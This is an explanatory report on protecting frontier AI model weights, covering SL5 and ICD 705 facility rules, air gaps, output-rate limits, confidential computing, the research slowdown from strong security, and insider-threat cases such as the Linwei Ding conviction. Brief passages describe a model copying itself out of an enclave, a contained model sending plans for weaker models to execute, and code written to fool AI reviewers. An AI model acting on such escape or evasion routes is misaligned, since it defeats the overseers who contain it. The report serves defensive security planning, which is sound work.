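Much of the physical design comes from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms in which people handle secrets. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* divides a site into Red Zones, which contain every machine with a network path to protected information, and Black Zones, which contain none. The rules for a Red Zone include these:

- Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with soundproofing.
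- There are no windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they don't open and have shielding against radio and light.
- Shielding keeps in the radio signals that all electronics give off, and separate power equipment prevents anyone from learning about the machines' work from the power line.
- All equipment uses cables, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.
- Sensors cover the entrances and the space inside, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes, or 15 if the secrets are in approved containers.

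Shielding matters because a spy agency might attack an isolated computer through the signals it leaks. Nevo lists these leaks among the known methods of attack, along with digital access to air-gapped networks. The signals don't carry a two-terabyte file, but they can reveal an encryption key that makes a stolen drive readable. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this kind of attack, but independent researchers can't easily check because manufacturers don't publish their designs.

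The Task Force lets a company choose a subset of the rules, depending on whether it is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and the loss of ideas. Soundproofing, for example, protects ideas much more than weights. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building, and the Task Force is unsure how much assurance that gives compared with a government inspection.

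If engineers are to stay in the city, their offices have to follow the same rules as the data centre. Thiergart considers this unavoidable, since hardly any of them would move to a data centre in the desert. Anyone who enters a Red Zone without an escort needs the highest of five levels of vetting, and a second person must be present. Taken literally, this rule applies to every researcher with a desk on the network, including those who never touch the weights.

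Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. IAPS mentions cables, cooling and power systems, and is most worried about parts made in China, which AI data centres still depend on. A cloud customer mostly relies on the provider to choose suppliers and check deliveries. Under the SL5 Standard, the company ranks its suppliers by how much damage each could do, buys from a list of approved manufacturers, and requires them to hold their subcontractors to the same rules. It also inspects parts for signs of counterfeiting and tampering. Thiergart argued that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so inspections have to offset some of the risk.

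### Letting researchers work on the model

A researcher who works in the cloud can log in from an ordinary laptop, start an experiment and install whatever software it needs. Depending on the company's internal rules, many people may be able to read the weights directly. An attacker then needs to steal one of their logins or get one of them to install a malicious software package.

The SL5 Standard allows direct use of the weights only inside the enclave. This covers training, fine-tuning, running the model, and interpretability research, which studies the model's internal calculations. Every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs there. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send the model questions and receive answers but can't copy it. An attacker has to get malicious code through testing and signing, which is much harder than stealing a password, though a patient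 insider might manage it.

The standard also restricts the AI models, which companies increasingly use to design and run experiments. Thiergart wants security teams to treat a model as a possible insider threat that might try to copy itself out of the enclave. Under the standard, a model's experiments run in confined environments outside the enclave. A powerful model could stay inside and send out only a plan for weaker models to carry out.

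### Serving customers

In the cloud, a commercial model runs on machines that accept requests from the internet. Customers use the model without having access to its weights. But an attacker can send requests too, and a flaw in the software that handles them might let the attacker into the machine that holds the model.

The SL5 Task Force's *Boundary Protection* bars the air-gapped network from containing any component that the public can reach, so employees can use the model but customers can't. Thiergart has asked whether companies could still run models for users at SL5, or whether everything would have to close.

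A company would therefore probably keep its unreleased models on the air-gapped network and sell other models through the cloud. When it releases one of the protected models, it has to put a copy on internet-connected machines, and a thief will target that copy. Unless the company finds a secure way to serve customers, SL5 protects a model's weights mainly during the months before release. That protection still matters a good deal, because the weights are most valuable to a thief during those months.

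### Limiting how much data can leave

Several intermediate designs are meant to provide some of the benefit of an air gap without cutting every connection. The simplest limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* requires such a limit around each enclave and calls for hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if an attacker has taken over all the software undetected.

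The right limit depends on the model's size and how much the company needs to send out. The table assumes a two-terabyte model and four bytes of text per token.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time needed to copy the weights | Text that fits through the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 2.5 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 250,000 tokens per second |
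| 100 kilobytes per second | 7.6 months | 25,000 tokens per second |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 2,500 tokens per second |

A few hundred researchers who read the model's answers could work within the third limit, perhaps even the fourth. The Task Force suggests saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer, or by combining results inside the enclave and sending out only the summary. A thief who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the times in the table to a quarter, so the company needs a generous margin.

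Limits on outgoing data work only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, as the Task Force notes. That may not be true of a popular commercial service. If customers receive a trillion tokens a day, the company sends out about 4 terabytes, twice the size of the model. If 100 sites share the work equally, each sends 40 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controlled one site and used its whole allowance would need 50 days to steal the model. But a thief who controlled all 100 could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in half a day. These limits are much better suited to an internal model than to one that millions of people use.

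### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and as they move between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are far too slow for large models. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are decrypted by keeping them in a sealed part of the machine, whose memory not even the operating system can read. The hardware also produces a signed proof of which program is running inside, and the key service checks this proof before releasing the key, which it does only for the approved program.

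If it all works, the AI company can run its model on a rival's computers without having to trust the rival's staff. An attacker with full control of the rented machine would see only encrypted data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer versions of the technology, and Nvidia built support for it into its H100 chip.

The protection has gaps, however. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's main processor for part of it, and commercial manufacturers don't claim to stop an attacker who can physically open the machine. The second gap is a problem when somebody else owns the data centre.

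The approved program is another target because it has to decrypt the weights to use them. Anyone who can secretly add a few lines of code to it can make it leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the AI company and the cloud provider each build the program from the same published code and check that the two builds are identical.

If the key is stored in the provider's ordinary key service, an attacker can still hijack the administrator's account and edit the key's access policy. RAND's SL4 and SL5 require a key that never leaves the sealed area, but some current systems of this kind have no permanent storage for one. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe also covers only running a finished model. If the company trains the model elsewhere and forgets to delete an unencrypted copy, these protections are wasted.

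In 2024, RAND's experts hoped that confidential computing would soon be ready, but two years later it still needs work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security, and using confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance. Cloud hosting with well-built confidential computing is clearly safer than cloud hosting without it, but it isn't yet as secure as an air-gapped facility.

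### Running a finished model in isolation

Isolation is much easier if the company only uses a model and doesn't develop one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would keep the critical components simple enough to prove mathematically that they behave as intended. RAND believes such a facility can be built today with proven technology, a claim no one makes for the full SL5 Standard.

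While developing a model, researchers write new code every day, bring in new data and save successive versions of the weights, and thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Running a finished model requires only one file of weights and one program to load it, and only short questions and answers pass in and out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a well-designed loading program can serve many models and may rarely need to change, so it is practical for the company to examine it line by line.

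The drawbacks of an air-gapped facility are few connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general business. An assistant that can't search the web or use a customer's other software would be hard to sell to most companies.

Governments already accept the limits of isolation. In 2024 Microsoft put a copy of GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, and Google sells a version of Gemini for customers' own air-gapped sites. So a cloud provider can run an air-gapped system. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026) describes classified clouds as one of the designs that have turned isolation from a simple matter of unplugging a cable into a goal that can be engineered in different ways.

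Isolation also causes some security problems. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* points out that most security tools for AI are designed to use a connection to check licences and receive information about new attacks. Without it, they gradually stop recognising new threats. F5 sells products for such networks, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the problem is familiar. Somebody has to carry in the updates, and each delivery gives attackers another opportunity.

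These government systems show that a frontier model can run behind an air gap. They provide much less evidence about whether a company could train its next model there. They also protect only their own copy of the weights, while the commercial copies stay in ordinary data centres.

### What is missing, and what would it cost?

Today, a company couldn't buy all the parts it would need to build everything in the SL5 Standard. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* and architecture overview identify several gaps.

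| What the design needs | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI chips that shut out the host computer, encrypt the links between chips and resist tampering | Commercial chips have some of these features. Manufacturers need years to add the rest. |
| A way to stop permitted operations from leaking weights when an attacker combines them | There is a research design from 2024. Nobody knows whether it suits ordinary training. |
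| Reliable detection of malicious training data | This is an unsolved research problem. |
| Long-distance links that the strongest states can't break into | The Task Force doesn't know whether several encryption devices in a row are enough. |

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also want a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which nobody has designed yet. Monitoring is also a weak point. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the fast networks between AI chips have no points where a security team could inspect and block traffic, so companies improvise. By contrast, government contractors have decades of experience with the windowless rooms, guards, alarms and cable ducts.

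Firm figures for time and cost are scarce. The Task Force published its first version in March 2026 and wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, which suggests two to three years for the slowest items if companies start at once. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres is still very rough. Anthropic's rents come to $125.2 billion over five years, so each 1% that stronger security added to them would cost about $1.25 billion.

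The price also depends on when a company decides to include security features. IAPS notes that including them in the original design is simpler and cheaper than adding them to a finished building, and that some can't be added later at all. Shielding and an unbroken outer shell are examples. Many of the data centres in Anthropic's $321.4 billion of leases may still be at a stage where the tenant can ask for such features.

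## How much would strong security slow an AI company down?

No company appears to have published a measurement of how much strong security slows its researchers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates, Anthropic (2026) reports building test environments to find out, but gives no result. Outsiders' guesses range from a slowdown of about 10% to a loss that no competitive company could accept. The guesses differ partly because "strong security" covers many restrictions, from those that affect only the few people who work directly on model weights to those that affect everyone in the company.

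### Where the time goes

Some of the delay happens only once, while engineers build the secure system instead of improving models. Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes an extreme case in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Painter writes that some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that such a company might have to stop its research and put the whole team on security. A company with thousands of engineers could reassign 30 of them with little effect on its research.

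The other delays recur every day. Researchers usually try something, look at the result, change a line of code and try again. The SL5 Task Force's standard allows only tested and signed code to run inside a Weight Enclave, so researchers can't work this way there. Suppose an attempt takes half an hour and approval takes two hours. A researcher who used to make 16 attempts in an eight-hour day would now make three. The real loss would be smaller, since people can submit several attempts together or do other work while they wait. A two-hour wait adds little to a two-month training run, so approvals mostly slow short, exploratory experiments.

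Two people must approve any critical operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest vetting level. If only a handful of employees hold it, everyone else has to wait for them to approve an operation or provide an escort into a secure area.

Some experiments produce more data than is allowed to leave the network. Interpretability researchers often record a model's internal activity as it reads text. A model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer generates 2 megabytes of recordings per token. A million tokens yield two terabytes, which is as much as the weights in the earlier examples and would take just as long to get out. The researchers have to analyse the recordings inside the enclave and send out only a summary. This is workable, but they need spare computers there and have to decide in advance what to look for.

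Restricting outside software would also slow a company down. AI researchers depend on many free packages, some maintained by only one or two volunteers, and on an ordinary computer they can install one in seconds. The "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists strict limits on such software among the measures needed against a determined state. A company can write its own replacements, but that takes engineers' time, and the new tools may be less secure because they may contain flaws that thousands of users would have found in a popular package.

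If the company imports the software instead, it must screen every update. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to screen everything a model might read, including code, prompts, configuration files, images and audio. People only need to review material the screening software flags, and they may check just a sample of it. How long researchers wait will therefore depend on how often the software raises false alarms.

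Compartmentalisation slows people who never touch the weights. A researcher who doesn't know that another team has tried an idea may spend weeks repeating it. Thiergart expects "prohibitive productivity costs" if AI companies adopt the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American government programmes. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected about 2,000 employees at the leading American company to have broad access to its newest insights through 2026. In the scenario, a security crackdown then cuts that number to 200, and later to about 100.

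Hiring would slow down too. Thiergart considers the American government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry. The industry also employs many foreign citizens, perhaps including some irreplaceable people in critical positions. A company that accepted only people with government clearances could immediately lose some of its best researchers.

### The growing cost of losing AI assistants

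Strong security can also cut researchers off from the AI models that help them. Other companies' assistants usually run on their makers' servers, so researchers on an isolated network can't use them unless the maker agrees to install a copy inside it. If only a few employees may use the company's own newest model, the rest have to work with an older one.

This loss is small while AI contributes little. It grows as models do more of the research, because the company then gives up a larger part of its total output. If the newest model makes a team *a* times as fast as without AI, and the model the team is allowed to use makes it *b* times as fast, a project takes *a/b* times as long as it would with the newest model. The figures below are invented.

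| Speed with the newest model | Speed with the permitted model | Extra time with the permitted model | Extra time with no AI at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.15 times | 9% | 25% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 33% | 100% |
| 5 times | 3 times | 67% | 400% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 100% | 900% |

Anthropic thinks that as soon as early 2027 its models might fully automate, or otherwise dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. A security rule that was a nuisance in 2024 could therefore become unbearable within a few years, even if nobody tightens it.

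For a similar reason, human approvals take up a larger share of the total time as AI speeds up the work. If an experiment takes ten days and its approval takes one, the approval adds 10% to the time. Once AI can do the experiment in a day, the same approval doubles the time. The company can let an AI reviewer approve the code, but the SL5 Task Force warns that attackers may write code to fool such reviewers.

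The standard avoids much of this loss by putting the assistants behind the air gap along with the researchers. It is intended mainly for a company close to automating AI research, so it doesn't require full human review of the experiments that models run outside the enclave. The losses in the table arise mainly if a company puts its newest model behind the air gap and leaves most of its researchers outside.

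Automation may even let companies tolerate compartmentalisation that would cripple them today. In Dean's scenario, they can separate their staff so strictly because AI is doing much of the research. A hundred people who direct thousands of AI agents may have less need to discuss ideas with the other 1,900. The hundred would still need access to the best models.

### Anthropic's attempt to find out

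Anthropic has publicly set out to measure the effect of extreme security on its work, and its *Previous goals* (2026) contains earlier versions of the plan. In February 2026, the company promised to start between one and three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April, each meant to answer its main open questions within six months. One of the seven candidates was a mock research environment that would imitate the company's main work at a very small scale under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The company wanted to learn how this would affect productivity.

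The mock environment was one of two projects that Anthropic had started by 2 April. In the first phase, the company planned to list the components it would need and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May. It warned that it might then give the project a lower priority. The other project was to develop a way to prove that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so that nobody could secretly replace or alter the model.

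On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase to 30 September. It moved the people and resources to a goal called "Leveling up across the board", a long list of smaller security improvements, and aims to achieve a strong majority of them by July 2027. The company expected this to do more for safety than its original plan. It also said early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

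There is a good argument for that decision, since a perfectly secure network that nobody can use for two years does little for a company with many ordinary weaknesses. But it also postponed the research that might have shown whether the scepticism was justified. If isolated networks take until 2027 or 2028, and models that can automate research arrive in early 2027, the company will have its most valuable models before it has the network to protect them.

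In its update of 19 October, Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the project. It had looked into the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped work, listed the controls it needed, and begun to introduce them. Most of the effort had gone into prototype environments, where staff ran workloads to test how much productivity they would lose. The company had not focused on the matching physical controls because it preferred to do other work. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon.

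The update doesn't include a measured slowdown or mention the analysis of costs and timelines that the company had planned for the first phase. The company may well have both, because it removes sensitive details from the public roadmap. Its full-time employees, its board and the trust that elects most of the board can read the full version. Three web searches found no figure published later by Anthropic or anyone else.

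Even a published figure could be too low or too high. A prototype without the physical controls would understate the slowdown from the complete system because it leaves out escorts, windowless offices and the ban on wireless devices. A very small test might also miss the confusion that arises when hundreds of teams can't see each other's work. On the other hand, researchers new to an awkward prototype will be slower than people who have used a finished system for a year.

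The company's next step, running finished models in isolation, won't reveal how much slower it would be at developing a new one there.

### What the estimates are based on

Nearly all the available numbers are guesses, and several describe something other than a slowdown in research.

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Security measures might slow a company by 10%. | This is an illustration in an argument about national policy. |
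| Thiergart | Extreme compartmentalisation would be prohibitively costly. | This is a judgement from work with AI companies. |
| Painter | A 30-person company might have to halt all its work. | Painter is passing on one person's remark. |
| Dean | SL5 would probably take more than six months and require government help. | Security professionals answered anonymous polls at workshops. |
| Dean | Moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months. | This is a forecast that assumes top priority from the government. |
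| Anthropic | It gives no public figure. | The company tested workloads in prototype environments. |

The polls that Dean reports are the closest thing to a survey on this question, but they are about how long a company would need to reach SL5, which doesn't determine how much slower it would work afterward. For example, a company might take a year to reach SL5 and then work at 95% of its former speed, or reach it quickly and then work at half speed.

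There seems to be no public comparison of how quickly similar software projects progress on isolated and ordinary networks. Armed forces and intelligence agencies could in principle make one, since they have employed programmers on isolated networks for decades. The results might not apply to AI research, where people run far more short experiments than in most software projects.

The 10% estimate from Situational Awareness could be about right for a company that isolates only its weights and lets researchers query the model freely from outside. Thiergart's warning is about a much stricter arrangement, with staff divided into small groups, so the two estimates don't really contradict each other. Little evidence supports either one.

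### What would a 25% slowdown do to a lead?

Suppose a company would finish its next model in 12 months and its closest rival would finish an equally good one in 15. If isolation makes research take 25% longer, the company also needs 15 months and loses its three-month lead. If it keeps working this way, it loses another three months on each later 12-month project.

The phrase "25% slower" can be misleading. A 12-month project needs 15 months if it takes 25% longer, but 16 if the team gets 25% less done each month. If isolation affects only 40% of the work, a 25% delay in that part adds 1.2 months to the whole project, which leaves the company with more than half its lead.

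GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic justified its February 2026 safety policy revision by arguing that a company slowing down alone to add protections could lose the lead to less responsible developers.

But a company that doesn't isolate its work can also lose its lead through theft. The next table is based on the assumptions that a theft would wipe out the three-month lead and that isolation would certainly prevent theft. The last column gives the chance of theft at which the company would keep the same average lead with or without isolation.

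| Extra time for research | Delay to a 12-month project | Lead that remains | Chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 2.4 months | 20% |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 1.8 months | 40% |
| 25% | 3 months | None | 100% |
| 50% | 6 months | Three months behind | No chance is high enough |

On these assumptions, a company that cares only about its lead should accept a 5% slowdown if it thinks a rival has a better than one-in-five chance of stealing the model, but it should never accept a 50% slowdown. The calculation overstates the benefit of isolation, since no network is certain to stop a state and a rival wouldn't learn everything from stolen weights. But it also leaves out the harm that criminals or hostile governments could do to other people with a stolen model, which might justify a much larger delay.

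Situational Awareness considers the country's interests and argues that every American company should accept the slowdown. If both companies' projects in the example take 25% longer, they finish after 15 and 18.75 months, and the leader's advantage grows from 3 months to 3.75. The essay argues that the United States would do far better to keep its lead while moving at 90% of its speed than to have rivals steal everything at once. That is right if theft is nearly certain. Otherwise, the choice also depends on how much foreign competitors gain while American companies work more slowly.

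A company can reduce the delay by isolating a project later. If it isolates only the last four months of a 12-month project, a 25% slowdown delays it by one month instead of three. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, recommends developing the tools for SL5 now without necessarily using all of them right away. It argues that having this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That seems largely true of buildings and special chips, but it is less true of security engineers, who are busy with other urgent work, as Anthropic's postponement in May showed.

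Waiting to tighten security is also risky. Situational Awareness predicts that the government will eventually demand a crackdown, and that companies will lose much more time if they have to introduce extreme measures from scratch than if they tighten security step by step. A company can follow both the advice to build secure systems early and the advice to switch them on late, but only if it rehearses in between. A network that researchers have never used will slow them down most in its first months, and delays may matter most then.

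### Would safety research suffer more?

Strict security could slow the work that makes AI models safe more than the work that makes them capable. Much current safety research consists of experiments on the most capable model available. Researchers train it in a new way to see whether it behaves better, or look for ways to get past the systems that monitor it. Many people need access to run many kinds of experiment on the same model that a security team wants to restrict. Capability researchers can often test an idea on a small model first and use the protected one for only a few large runs.

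If security slows capability research and safety research by different amounts, that difference matters more than the total delay. Suppose isolation makes capability research take 20% longer and safety research 40% longer. Twelve months of capability work now takes 14.4 months, and in that time safety researchers complete only what used to take them 10.3 months. The next model arrives later, but with 14% less safety work done. If the two percentages were reversed, it would arrive with 17% more.

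Nobody has measured whether strong security slows capability research or safety research more. Capability researchers also need the enclave for training and fine-tuning, while safety researchers can do a good deal by asking the model questions from outside it. In February, Anthropic listed a pilot that would have tested this among its candidate projects, but it chose others. Staff in the pilot would have used models only through an interface, even for research and training, and never handled the raw weights.

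Strong security would make independent evaluators' work harder. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies with deeper access than outsiders usually get. At SL5, these evaluators would need an escort or the highest level of vetting, and a company could use either requirement as an excuse to keep critics out.

Isolation also improves safety in a way that experiments can't replace, because a network that keeps thieves out makes it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself to outside computers. Thiergart doesn't believe any design could contain a superintelligent AI forever, but thinks strong containment could give people more time to find better solutions. Safety researchers might therefore work more slowly and still have longer to finish. A company can also help them by giving their experiments priority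 in the approval queue and reserving computers for them inside the enclave. It could decide to do both before it builds anything.

### Could better tools reduce the delay?

Governments have developed advanced weapons, satellites and code-breaking systems in secret, so difficult engineering is possible in isolation. Some private companies keep secrets well too. Situational Awareness gives the example of quantitative trading firms, which compete fiercely and still protect what they know, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

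These examples are more encouraging about secrecy than about speed. A spy agency doesn't lose customers if a project finishes three months late. A trading firm competes as hard as an AI company, but it doesn't have to protect terabytes of weights from a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing them its top priority. Thiergart therefore wants to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones for the rest.

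Unlike earlier secret projects, AI companies make the best coding assistants in the world and can run them inside their own isolated networks. An assistant there could check imported software, rewrite a missing package overnight, and explain to a researcher why the security system rejected a program. Most of the irritation of isolated work comes from small tasks like these, and a company with good internal tools might avoid much of it. The assistant would also need monitoring, since a compromised one could approve malicious code.

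Good tools take time to develop because many problems appear only when people start to use the network. For example, a company may find that its security rules make it hard to work from home. If it discovers this two years early, it can open a second secure office nearer to where its researchers live, or try different rules for different jobs. If it discovers this only during an emergency, it will probably just ban working from home, and some of its researchers will leave.

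## Which lighter measures do companies take, and what can they stop?

Frontier AI companies also take security measures that let researchers keep working at their usual desks and computers. They train staff, hand out login keys, screen job applicants, watch for odd behaviour and restrict access to certain projects and rooms. A company can introduce most of these measures within months, at a tiny fraction of the price of an air-gapped building. They stop many ordinary attacks but do much less against a trusted employee who decides to help an outsider.

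### Does security training work?

Much security training is about phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. A company typically requires a yearly course and sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks on one sees a short lesson.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to various kinds of lesson or to none, and sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Having recently taken the yearly course made no significant difference. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update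 a password, but about 31% clicked on a notice about holiday policy.

An earlier study at a large company, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), found that lessons given after someone clicked a phishing link could even make them more likely to click again. But it also found that a button for reporting suspicious emails helped the company spot new phishing campaigns quickly.

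AI researchers may be warier than hospital staff, but they also face more skilful attackers. Suppose an attacker writes to 20 employees, each with a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, that figure only falls to 82%. A one-hour course for 5,000 employees takes about two and a half years of one person's work, which is a small share of the company's working time, but it provides very little protection from phishing.

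Training might do more against elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards technical secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include awareness training at the second of their five levels partly because researchers may not know which details are secret. That reason seems sensible, but there is little evidence on whether such training works.

### Login keys

A hardware login key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is present. It responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can use. In research published in 2019, Google and two American universities compared keys with other ways of confirming a login.

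| Second step at login | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% |

Google has required its staff to log in with physical security keys since 2017. In 2018 it reported no successful phishing of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since the requirement began. At about $50 a key, buying two for each of 5,000 employees would cost $500,000, and each login takes a few extra seconds. A company choosing between keys and more phishing training should buy the keys.

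Security keys don't help once an attacker controls a laptop on which the owner has already logged in. An attacker may also persuade the help desk to register a new key. Nor do keys stop a disloyal employee, who already has one.

### Checking applicants

Some attackers try to get inside a company by applying for jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its share offering, said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic expects this to continue, and warns that state-backed groups and competitors could also pressure employees after they join.

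An ordinary background check confirms an applicant's identity, degrees and former jobs, and looks for a criminal record. It usually costs a few hundred dollars at most and takes days or weeks. It can expose an invented career but may fail if the applicant has stolen a real person's identity. In 2024 KnowBe4, which sells security training, hired an applicant who was using a real American's identity and had passed four video interviews and a background check. According to KnowBe4, the new employee was North Korean and began loading malware as soon as the company's laptop arrived.

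Meeting new employees in person before giving them access would make this trick much harder, for the price of a flight. It wouldn't expose a genuine engineer whom a foreign agency had trained and sent, a method that RAND calls candidate placement. No check at hiring can identify an employee who changes sides later.

### Watching people who already work there

Insider monitoring is meant to catch threats that vetting can't. Software records each employee's logins, searches, file transfers and door entries, and alerts an investigator when they depart from that employee's normal pattern. Other software blocks sensitive files from leaving the network. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but gave no figures that would let an outsider judge them.

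False alarms are the main running cost. In an invented example, five of 5,000 employees plan to steal something. The software flags four of them, along with 1% of everyone else, or about 50 innocent people. If each investigation takes a week, the 54 cases are just over a year's work for one full-time investigator. The company can afford that, but more than nine in ten of the people it investigates have done nothing wrong. Rejecting applicants on the same evidence would do the company much more harm, because each false alarm would lose it a recruit.

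Companies have hired people who understand espionage. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report of November 2026, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's board includes a former head of the NSA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A former deputy director of the CIA sits on an Anthropic advisory council.

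The salaries of a few former intelligence officers are a small expense for these companies. These officers know how a foreign service picks and approaches a target, and they know whom to call in government. But the agencies they come from have had traitors too. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who spied for money, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who spied out of conviction. Both went undetected for well over a decade in organisations with far stricter vetting than any AI company.

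### The Google engineer

The case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows that an insider can get past monitoring. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets for taking thousands of pages about Google's AI technology to benefit China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

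The Justice Department described a simple method in its 2024 indictment. Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The uploads continued for about a year. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if Ding was at work.

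RAND's list for level 3 includes controls on copying and pasting, which might have stopped the first step. These controls would also irritate honest engineers who routinely move text between programs.

In September 2026 a judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The sentence was light, since economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count. The prospect of prison and a ruined career may still deter an engineer tempted by money. It probably does little to deter a government that uses such people, and a conviction doesn't recover the stolen secrets.

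### Limiting what each person can reach

Compartmentalisation reduces the damage even if no one identifies the thief. The table uses the staff numbers from Dean's scenario and assumes that each person who knows an insight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others.

| People who know the insight | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% |
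| 200 | 18% |
| 100 | 10% |

If a company divides ten insights among ten separate groups of 200, the chance of at least one leak is still 86%, but each leak reveals one insight instead of all ten. But the groups duplicate work and talk to each other less, which is why strict compartmentalisation is so unpopular with researchers.

OpenAI has used a fairly mild version, which its staff call tenting. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that people working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. But according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The density of the code may once have deterred thieves,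 but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

One of Reuters' sources said that an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. That is a large share for a measure meant to be light. Dividing a codebase that thousands of people already use takes far more work than starting with separate codebases.

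Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also limits what it publishes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The delay protects an idea only until rivals find it themselves. It also slows outside science and deprives researchers of some recognition.

Two-person approval can stop a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen login. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required such approval for access to model weights. If a company needs 40 approvals a day at five minutes each, they take 3 hours and 20 minutes of staff time, plus any waiting. The protection is lost if the second person approves every request without reading it. Two-person approval also protects weights better than ideas, because employees can remember ideas.

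A company's internal AI assistant can undo all this work if it can read every project, because an employee may get from it what they couldn't open themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this as a method of attack and note that it can also happen by accident. An assistant therefore needs the same access limits as the person using it.

### Rooms and a recording device

Restricted rooms are meant to stop people from overhearing a meeting or reading a screen. Constantin reports that other Meta employees can't enter the building that houses the company's Superintelligence Lab, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has turnstiles and closed-off areas, and separates its private meeting rooms from those open to visitors. Doors and turnstiles are cheap compared with computing power, but they don't stop people who have permission to enter, and they do little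 to stop someone from following those people in.

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, nine days later. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the room had no camera when someone installed the device. Cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although the engineer had no permission to use it. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television.

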